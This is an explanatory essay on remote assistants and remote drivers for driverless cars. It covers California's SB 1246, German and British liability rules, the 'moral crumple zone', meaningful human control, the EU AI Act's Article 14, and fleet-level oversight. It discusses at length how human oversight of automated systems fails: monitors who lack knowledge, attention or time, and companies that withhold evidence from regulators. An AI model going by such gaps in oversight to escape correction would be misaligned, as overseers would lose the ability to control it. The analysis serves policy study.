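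The objection about jobs does not depend on safety. Markey complained that driving work was leaving the country altogether. The Service Employees International Union sponsored SB 1246, and the Teamsters and other unions backed it. Unions have a legitimate interest in where the work goes, but their argument would be just as strong if the staff in the Philippines made fewer mistakes than those in Michigan.

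Enforcement seems to be the best reason for a location rule, as the Law Commission thought. After a fatal crash, investigators may need to question the assistant under oath, seize the workstation or bring charges, which is far easier if the assistant works in the same country. The reason applies as much to an assistant who gives a harmful answer as to a remote driver.

### How SB 1246 changed

The March 2026 version of SB 1246 contained the staffing ratio of one to five and would have required remote assistants, remote drivers and the technicians who attend incidents to be in the United States and hold a California driving licence. California normally gives licences only to residents, so Waymo's staff in Arizona and Michigan would have had as much trouble complying as those in the Philippines.

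Opponents of California Senate Bill 1246 included Zoox, Nuro, Aurora and the United Spinal Association, which represents wheelchair users. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), a public comment by a libertarian think tank, criticised the bill as a set of rigid rules that departed from performance-based regulation. This is a fair criticism of the licence rule, which would have accepted a poor assistant in Fresno but not an excellent one in Arizona.

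By July, the bill no longer included the ratio. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance noticed that the bill still defined an "autonomous passenger service vehicle" but never used the term, and suspected that the definition was left over from an earlier version. The Assembly passed the final bill 65 to 11, and the Senate accepted the changes 28 to 7.

From 1 July 2028, the enacted text of SB 1246 requires remote drivers, but not remote assistants, to be in the United States. Waymo can therefore keep its assistants in the Philippines. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* makes this easy to miss by mentioning the new rule and Waymo's staff abroad in the same paragraph. Remote drivers also need a licence of the right class that is "valid for operation in California". This could be a licence from another state, since California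 lets visitors drive on one.

The legislature still declares in the law's opening findings that anyone who controls a vehicle remotely or provides "remote input" must be in the United States, to limit latency. The law, however, applies this requirement only to remote drivers. This narrower rule fits the evidence on latency better, because delay matters far more for steering than for advice, but it does not address the difficulty of investigating an assistant abroad.

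The location rule may also be difficult to enforce. It is in a different chapter from both the law's definition of a remote driver and the penalties that cities can seek. It requires the remote driver to be in the United States, rather than prohibiting companies from using drivers elsewhere. If a company stationed an employee abroad, the employee would be the one breaking the rule as literally written. The DMV could avoid this result by making compliance a condition of the company's permit.

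Cities can seek penalties from the manufacturer of up to $5,000 for each failure to dispatch technicians or report a systemwide problem as the law requires. The penalty can reach $10,000 if a vehicle obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician. The Office of Senator Cortese's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* says the purpose is to give emergency crews somebody who can act.

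### Federal proposals

No US federal rule sets a licence or location requirement specifically for remote assistants. In September 2026, the Department of Transportation published a national strategy that announces work on performance standards for automated driving systems. According to Legal 500, the strategy creates no binding obligations.

Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act (H.R. 10033) would require a 24-hour hotline and have NHTSA set minimum standards for how driverless vehicles support emergency crews. Legal 500 does not expect Congress to act on it before the current session ends in January 2027, after which Mullin would have to introduce it again. Markey's promised bill would require companies to disclose more about their remote staff. This would give courts and regulators more evidence, but it would not by itself determine who is liable, which the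 states decide for now.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame an accident on the human closest to a machine, although that human had little control over it. The term alludes to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human similarly absorbs the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

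In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish discusses the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators misunderstood what was happening and made mistakes, partly because the designers had given them a light that suggested a valve had closed when it was still open. Elish also examines the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected after the aircraft's speed sensors iced up, leaving the pilots to fly an aircraft whose behaviour they did not understand.

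The Tempe crash had a similar legal outcome. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault for watching a phone, but the case still shows that criminal law can punish the person in the seat for inattention without punishing the company for the design and supervision that made the inattention deadly.

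### Testing the laws on one wrong answer

Suppose a remote assistant receives a query from a driverless car about whether a school bus has its signals on, looks at a few seconds of video, and answers "No." The car drives off and hits a child. The assistant chose the answer, but the company chose the wording of the question, the video the assistant saw, how quickly it expected a reply, and how much the answer affected the car's driving.

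The remote assistant is the easiest person to blame, because the company's log would show their name, the time and their wrong answer. Dozens of engineers may have contributed over several years to the decision to let one reply set a car moving, and the log would not show that decision as a mistake.

The concept does not fit perfectly, because the operators at Three Mile Island were struggling with a whole power station, whereas the assistant had one question to answer and could have answered it correctly. An assistant who clicked without looking would deserve some of the blame. But if they looked carefully at an unclear picture, holding them responsible for the child's injuries would make them liable as if they were the driver, even though they didn't have a driver's control of the vehicle.

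The table shows how the different laws would probably handle a claim after a mistake by a remote assistant or a remote driver.

| Law and role | Who compensates the injured person | When the remote person is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, technical supervisor | The keeper and its insurer, without proof of fault | If the claimant proves a negligent or deliberate breach of duty |
| Germany, remote driver | The keeper and its insurer, without proof of fault | Unless the driver proves that they took proper care |
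| Great Britain, remote assistant | The vehicle's insurer, once the vehicle is authorised as self-driving | Under general law; the 2024 Act puts the main duties on companies |
| Great Britain, remote driver under the Law Commission's advice | An insurer or the company, without proof of fault | For bad driving, but not for faults beyond the driver's control |
| California, remote assistant | Normally the company, if the claimant proves negligence or a defect | Under general negligence law |
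| California, remote driver | Normally the company, if the claimant proves negligence or a defect | Under general negligence law, with possible traffic penalties as a driver |

Of the laws already in full operation, Germany's rules for technical supervisors protect a remote assistant best. The child's family would get compensation without having to show whether the assistant, the software or both had failed, so they would have little reason to pursue the assistant. The British Act could protect assistants even better once it is fully in force, because regulators could also penalise the company for a system that let one wrong answer put a child in danger. Germany's remote drivers are more exposed to liability because they must prove that they took care, though the rules on latency and stored data give them a realistic chance of proving it.

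None of these laws prevents a prosecutor from charging an assistant whose negligence contributed to a death, or a company from dismissing that assistant. Waymo already withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake. This is a sensible precaution, but it would not fix the cause if the question was badly worded. Regulators could require companies to preserve the question, the pictures and the assistant's response time, and to test whether other trained assistants make the same mistake. If one in ten of them also said "No", the company would have a design problem that retraining one person could not solve.

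The opposite risk is that nobody is held responsible. A company could argue that its remote assistant only gave advice and the software made the decision, while the software's developer could reply that it reasonably relied on information from a human. German law avoids this problem for compensation by making the vehicle's keeper pay in either case. In California, a victim's family would have to prove that somebody was negligent or that the product was defective, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

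## Whether the power to override amounts to meaningful oversight

A remote employee can have a command to stop a driverless car without knowing that the car is in trouble. Having the command therefore doesn't show that the employee was in a position to prevent a crash, though many people would say it does. California relies partly on their view when it requires every remote assistant to have a stop command. A law can make a company pay for a crash whether or not anybody was in a position to prevent it.

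### From a stop command to human oversight

The case for counting a remote override as human oversight has three steps:

1. A remote person can stop or redirect the vehicle.
2. Whoever can stop or redirect a vehicle controls it.
3. The vehicle is therefore under human oversight.

The first premise, that remote staff can stop or redirect a vehicle, holds for only some companies. Tesla's staff can drive a car at low speed, and assistants in California can stop one. Aurora's assistants cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck. Assistants who can only send advice cannot redirect a vehicle if its software rejects that advice.

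The power to override a driverless vehicle is not meaningful oversight if the person who holds it does not know when to use it. Train passengers can pull the emergency brake, but they do not control the train. They cannot see the signals, and watching for danger is not their job, so if the train passes a red signal, they have no idea that they should pull the brake. A remote assistant who is busy with another car is in much the same position.

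A defender of the argument could narrow the second premise to the claim that whoever can stop a vehicle when it needs stopping controls it. This is far more plausible, but the first premise would then have to be that the remote person can stop the vehicle when it needs stopping. To do that, they must find out in time that it needs stopping, and having a stop command does not ensure that they will.

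The second premise also leaves out people who shape a car's behaviour but cannot stop it. For example, an engineer who sets how confident the software must be before it drives past a school bus affects thousands of cars, but may be unable to stop any of them in real time. The power to override is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for control.

### Tracking and tracing

The most influential attempt to define what control requires came out of the debate about autonomous weapons, where governments and campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" before anyone had defined it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for it and began to apply them to automated driving. They started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible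 for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors while a neighbour needs help fails the first part of this test, because they see a strong reason to go out but cannot act on it.

The first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. It must do so in a wide range of circumstances, including new ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with image software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. Its answers were right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

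The Waymo cars in Austin that drove past school buses to avoid blocking them had a similar fault. They were responding to a human reason, but the wrong one for the situation. Keeping out of a bus's way is normally a good reason to move, but there is a much better reason to stay put while children are boarding.

The reasons a car responds to can be those of designers or legislators as well as those of the person at the controls. A car that reliably waits for school buses therefore meets the tracking condition in that situation even if nobody is watching it. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla drivers, divides the reasons that matter in driving into moral (obeying the rules), strategic (getting home), tactical (overtaking) and operational (steering). A remote assistant mostly contributes at the tactical level, for example by choosing a way round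 an obstacle, and the designers have already settled most of the rest.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a weapon can fail this condition because nobody meets both requirements. The programmers know the weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

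Remote assistance could separate responsibility for a decision from knowledge of its effects. The engineers know how much weight the car gives to an assistant's "No", but may regard the assistant as the person who decides. Assistants may not realize that a wrong answer will make the car drive off, even though they know the mistake is theirs. A company could close this gap by showing assistants how the car responds to each kind of answer, and by making a named engineer responsible for how much the car relies on those answers.

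Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. A remote assistant would need to find out before a shift how quickly the stop command works and under what conditions the car ignores advice.

The theory is limited as a test because its two conditions are difficult to measure. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) notes a lack of methods for directly evaluating whether drivers have meaningful control over driving automation, and tries to fill the gap by combining questionnaires with measurements of behaviour. It deals with people in the driver's seat, so its method would need adapting for remote staff. Meaningful control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon unlawfully still has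 meaningful control over it, and a company that knowingly let its cars block ambulances would have meaningful control over the cars. This would make the company easier to blame but would not help the people in the ambulances.

### What an effective overseer needs

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system of machines and people. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and gives four conditions that the individual overseer needs to meet.

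- **Causal power.** The overseer must be able to change what the system does or what results from it. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option", and so is advice that the system ignores by default.
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer must know enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** The overseer must be able to decide on an action and carry it out, which requires attention as well as a clear head. Sterz and colleagues mention someone who watches a fleet of autonomous vehicles and finds the job so dull that their mind inevitably wanders. That oversight would be ineffective.
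- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer must want to reduce the risk, and not be working towards a conflicting goal.

The first three conditions are also their conditions for moral responsibility. An assistant who could not have known that a car was in danger was therefore an ineffective overseer, but not to blame for that. This is a reason to object when an assistant becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for something they could not control.

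Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that weakens the other conditions. For a moving vehicle, time to act deserves to be a condition in its own right, because it often decides the matter and anyone can estimate it:

time needed = time to understand the scene + time to react + signal delay + time to stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph and a remote person can order a controlled stop that slows it by 3 m/s every second. Braking takes about 4.5 seconds. Someone who is already watching and understands the scene might react in one second, and the signal might add 0.3 seconds, for a total of 5.8 seconds. An assistant who has only just opened the cameras and needs seven more seconds to judge the surrounding traffic would take 12.8 seconds. At 65 mph, even the person already watching would need about 11 seconds.

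A car travelling at 30 mph takes about 15 seconds to reach a fire scene that becomes visible 200 m ahead. That is plenty of time for a person already watching the car's progress to respond, but a remote assistant who has just connected has very little to spare. If a child runs out from behind a parked car, there may be only one or two seconds, which is too little time for either of them to respond.

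### Four roles compared

The table applies the four conditions, plus time to act, to a safety driver and three kinds of remote staff. It combines self-control and intentions in one column.

| Role | Power to change what the car does | Knowledge of the situation | Attention and intentions | Time to act | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Steering and brakes, without delay | Direct view of the road | Attention fades on uneventful trips; own safety is at stake | Usually enough if already watching | Meaningful oversight while attentive |
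| Remote driver | Full, while the link works | Live but delayed pictures | Driving holds their attention | Enough at low speed | Meaningful control while driving, but no oversight before taking over |
| Remote monitor with a stop command | Can only stop the car | Depends on the camera views and the number of cars | Attention fades; no personal danger | Enough for hazards that develop slowly | Meaningful for one car, or very few, and slow hazards |
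| Remote assistant | Advice, and in California a stop command | Only about the car being helped | Occupied with one request after another | Enough if the car is waiting | Meaningful for a single decision, but no oversight between requests |

The safety driver is best placed to override the vehicle because they already see the road and can brake immediately. Whether this amounts to meaningful oversight depends on the driver's attention, and hardly on speed or signal delay. In the Tempe crash, the safety driver could reach the brake pedal but was not watching the road.

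A remote driver takes the place of the automated driving system, so they are not really overseeing it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to work: people take over when the system fails, they detect its errors, or they and the system together do better than either alone. An on-call remote driver provides the first, but does not detect errors while the software is driving unless also assigned to watch it.

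Whether a remote driver provides meaningful oversight also depends on what happens if the link degrades where the automated driving system cannot cope, such as at a construction site. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote driving only where the vehicle can bring itself to an adequate stop without the link, using dedicated equipment. Safety would then depend less on the remote driver's power to intervene, so it would be more reasonable to rely on that power.

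Remote monitoring is the hardest case to judge. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the person notices it and interprets it correctly. Somebody who watches one car through good cameras, in short shifts, could meet all three requirements when the car approaches a flooded street or a road that the police have closed. A monitor watching five cars would miss many hazards, and one watching a single car might miss some after an hour without incident. Whether the oversight is meaningful therefore depends on staffing as much as on the stop command. A command that can only stop the car is also of little use on a tram line, where stopping is dangerous.

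The remote assistant fails the knowledge condition between requests, and improving the stop command would not change that. The assistant comes much closer to meaningful oversight during a request. The Waymo car in Austin was stationary when it sent its question about the school bus, the assistant's answer decided what it did next, and there was presumably time for a second look. Most of the conditions were met, but the answer was still wrong, because the conditions make good oversight possible without ensuring it. The answer was worse than none by the standard of Gaube and colleagues, who measure effectiveness by whether oversight makes harm less likely or less severe.

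### How a requirement for oversight can backfire

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, studied policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Green (2021) identifies two flaws in these policies. First, people are unable to do what the policies expect of them. Second, by promising a human safeguard that people can't provide, the policies make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) attributes the first flaw partly to overseers having many cases to review on a tight schedule.

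Some of Green's objection applies to driverless cars. People who believe that somebody is watching each car may ask fewer questions about what the software does by itself. A company that can blame a remote assistant's mistake may also avoid questions about why its software acted on it. But California requires a safety case for the driving system in addition to remote staff, so a company cannot offer a stop command in place of evidence that the car drives safely. Green's objection is therefore stronger against public claims about "human oversight" than against the permit rules as a whole.

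Green proposes requiring agencies to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all, and to provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could go ahead. The evidence requirement would suit remote assistance well. A company that relies on monitors to stop its cars could be asked to use recorded hazards to show how often its monitors notice them in time.

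*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) supports Green's concern about accountability with a technical analysis. It classifies ways human-in-the-loop arrangements can fail, finds that the causes are often outside the human's control, and warns lawmakers against scapegoating that person.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that regulators often add a person to an automated process without deciding what the person is for. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Combining people and machines can create weaknesses that neither had alone, though the lists suggest that the combination will have the strengths of both.

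Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for the human, several of which apply to remote staff:

- In a *corrective* role, the person fixes errors. An assistant who tells a car that a shape is only steam does this.
- In a *resilience* role, the person is a backstop when the system fails. The stop command belongs here.
- In a *friction* role, the person slows a process down. Waymo's confirmation checks at dark traffic lights did so, with far too much success during the power cut.
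- In an *interface* role, the person helps others deal with the system, for example by talking to a passenger or a police officer.
- In an *accountability* role, the person is there to bear responsibility.
- In a *"warm body"* role, the person is there mainly to preserve a human job.

The remaining roles are to give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, and stand in for human judgement or values.

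One employee may have several of these roles, which can conflict. An assistant should take their time when adding friction but be quick when clearing blocked streets. The unions that backed California's SB 1246 had an interest in the warm-body role, while the bill's supporters in the legislature mostly talked about emergencies. A requirement to have a remote assistant does not specify which of these jobs the assistant must be able to do well. Crootof and colleagues recommend that policymakers state the role first and then regulate the whole system of people and machines, as regulators have done with railways and nuclear reactors.

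### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor its operation, stay aware that they may trust it too readily, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse its output, and intervene or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

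Sterz and colleagues compared a near-final version of the Act with their own conditions. The powers to reverse and stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the duties about understanding and monitoring correspond to epistemic access. Intentions are largely missing because the law regulates what people do. They criticise the list as uneven because it is very specific about a stop button but vague about understanding the system, and because it singles out one psychological bias among many. Crootof and colleagues had earlier used the 2021 draft of the Act as an example of how not to regulate.

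For a driverless car, the most important omission from Article 14 of the EU AI Act would be time to respond. The article does not limit how many systems one person may oversee or say how much warning they must get. A remote assistant with a stop command would seem to satisfy the requirement that an overseer be able to interrupt the system. It is much more doubtful that someone who sees a car only on request can properly monitor its operation, but a company could argue that continuous monitoring would be disproportionate.

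One paragraph of Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may normally act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. A similar rule for the riskiest remote assistance requests would have required a second person to confirm the decision about the school bus.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to cars and trucks. The Act exempts products covered by certain older laws, including those on motor vehicle approval, from most of its requirements. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts future vehicle rules that concern AI safety components. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic management, but this seems to mean infrastructure such as traffic control rather than vehicles.

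A robotaxi company therefore cannot breach Article 14 merely by assigning each remote assistant too many cars. Article 14's influence will depend on how much of it the Commission writes into the vehicle rules. The Commission could also use those rules to add requirements that Article 14 lacks, such as a maximum response time.

### What remote staff can do without preventing crashes

Judging remote staff only by whether they can prevent a crash would undervalue them, because many of the harms that driverless cars cause develop over minutes. When a car blocks a fire engine, strands a passenger or stops on a ramp, remote staff have time to understand the scene, and the car is often stationary. In these cases, they can meet every condition of effective oversight.

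Tandon and colleagues point out that emergency crews can override the decisions of current driverless vehicles only through remote assistance or a manual procedure, which takes time and gives the crews more to coordinate. This is a fair criticism of slow help, but it also supports having someone available remotely. A police officer may want to know whether the car has a passenger, whether it is about to move and who can get it out of the way. The remote employee can answer these questions, even if they could never have prevented the incident the officer is attending.

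Passengers with disabilities may benefit most from remote assistance. Tandon and colleagues give the example of a car that correctly parks next to a dropped kerb but does not recognise that construction equipment is blocking the ramp, so a passenger who uses a wheelchair cannot get to the pavement. A remote assistant who talks to the passenger for ten seconds could suggest a better place to stop.

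Remote staff can also limit harm after a collision. The assistant who called the emergency services in Santa Monica could not have prevented the car from hitting the child, but the child would have been worse off if the car had been empty with no remote staff to make that call.

These benefits justify employing remote staff, but they do not show that a person oversees the driving. In Crootof and colleagues' terms, they come mostly from the resilience and interface roles. A company could honestly defend its remote centre by saying that it helps when cars get stuck, and rely on evidence about the software for any claims about avoiding collisions.

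### When an override could make the car less safe

A more radical objection based on that evidence is that letting a human overrule a driverless car could cause more crashes than it prevents, if the car crashes less often than a human driver.

In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of driving without a person at the wheel, up to January 2025, with estimated crash rates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's later figures for 127 million miles, up to September 2025, showed about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries. In 2024, the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined liability claims for 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily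 injury than human drivers would have caused.

Waymo produced or helped to produce all these figures, but the insurance claims came from people with a reason to report any damage. The differences are also too large to explain away easily. The figures are weaker evidence about deaths, because Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, and so human drivers would be expected to have only one or two in 127 million miles. The figures cover only Waymo's cars on the roads they used at the time, not Tesla's or Zoox's.

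Comparisons of Waymo's safety record with that of the average human driver do not settle the question of override, for two reasons. First, the record covers Waymo's cars together with their remote assistants, so it includes any help or harm from the assistants. Second, the average human driver is the wrong comparison for a remote monitor, who would leave the car alone almost all the time and step in only when it seemed to be making a mistake. The relevant question is whether the monitor or the car is right when they disagree.

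An invented example shows how the answer can change. Suppose that in ten million miles a fleet makes ten dangerous mistakes that the software does not notice, and that half of them would injure somebody. Monitors stop the car in time in three of these cases. They also stop cars needlessly 200 times, and one of these stops leads to an injury, perhaps because another vehicle runs into the car.

| | Original software | Improved software |
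|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes | 10 | 2 |
| Injuries the monitors prevent | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Injuries from needless stops | 1 | 1 |
| Net effect of the override | 0.5 fewer injuries | 0.7 more injuries |

The monitors are equally good in both columns, but better software leaves them fewer mistakes to catch. In reality they would probably get worse, because they would have less to keep them alert. A company could make needless stops less dangerous, for example by having the car pull over instead of braking in its lane, or it could allow an override only when the monitor has good evidence.

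Aviation has dealt with a version of this problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe collision avoidance systems, which coordinate a manoeuvre between two aircraft on a dangerous course. In a split-second emergency, the pilot is expected to follow the system by default, but may override it for good reason, for example if the other pilot is obviously ignoring it. Driverless cars could similarly leave emergencies to the software and give people more authority over decisions that allow time to think.

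It also matters whether an override makes the car move or stop. In the January 2024 red-light incident and at the school bus in Austin, a remote person's input led a waiting car to move. These cases are a good argument against letting one person's answer send a car forward, but a weak one against letting a person order it to stop. An attentive person could help most when the software has misunderstood a situation, and even an excellent safety record would not show that the car is right in that situation.

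### Overseeing the fleet instead of the car

A company might concede that its remote assistants do not oversee each car but argue that its managers and the regulator oversee the fleet as a whole. Managers can ground the fleet, restrict it to certain streets or change its software, and the regulator can withdraw the company's permit.

Several theories support this reply. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, people correct individual outputs before those outputs do harm. In the systemic layer, they look for patterns and redesign the system. In the compliance layer, they enforce rules and contracts. Calvert's *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) similarly distinguishes people close to a vehicle's operation, such as its driver, from more distant people, such as designers and regulators, who can also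 exercise control.

Missy Cummings, the engineer who called for regulation of remote assistance after the San Francisco power cut, took a stronger position on weapons in 2019. According to Calvert, she argued that people make mistakes when they work with automation, so systems that outperform them at a task should be certified to do it. Calvert replies that certification is itself a form of human control, because the certifier takes on responsibility. That seems right, but it leaves open the hard questions of how well a system must perform and how anyone can test it thoroughly enough.

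People who oversee a fleet can notice faults that no assistant can. Suppose a software fault makes a car wrongly pass one stopped school bus in every 200. An assistant might never see a case, but a fleet that meets 400 stopped buses a day would produce about two cases a day, and somebody comparing the reports would notice within a week. The people overseeing the fleet also have time to think, and a software change can correct the fault in every car.

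Fleet-level oversight can still fail on each of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. The Cruise crash shows how a lack of knowledge can make it fail. California's DMV had the power to take the cars off the road, but Cruise had allegedly kept the worst part of the video from it. A regulator that does not know how often remote staff give wrong answers has a similar but less dramatic problem.

The Austin school bus case shows how oversight can fail on intentions. Waymo could have kept its cars off the road while school buses were running, as the school district requested, but it refused. It may have believed that refusing was safer. But a manager who loses revenue by grounding the fleet has what Sterz and colleagues call a role conflict, and is not well placed to judge when the risk has become too high. A company could reduce the conflict by deciding in advance how many violations of a given kind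 would trigger a pause, and by giving the decision to someone whose pay does not depend on the number of trips.

Causal power can also fail, because an order to stop the fleet travels over the same link as all other communication with the cars. If the reports about Wuhan are right, Baidu had lost contact with its cars, so nobody could have remotely directed them off the ring road. Even if a car receives the order, it needs somewhere safe to stop.

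The most basic limitation of fleet-level oversight is that it usually begins after something has gone wrong, often several times. It can protect children at bus stops next month, but it comes too late for a child who is about to cross in front of a moving car. That child's safety depends on what the designers did beforehand and on whether the car recognises the bus.

The reply is therefore partly right. Driverless cars can be under meaningful human control without anyone watching each one, provided that identifiable people understand how the cars behave, receive accurate data about them and are willing to take them off the road. This does not support the claim that a remote assistant's stop command amounts to oversight, because the people who meet these conditions are not the remote assistants. Besides testing whether an assistant can stop a car, a regulator should therefore ask who at the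 company can ground the fleet, what information that person receives, and when they last used that power.
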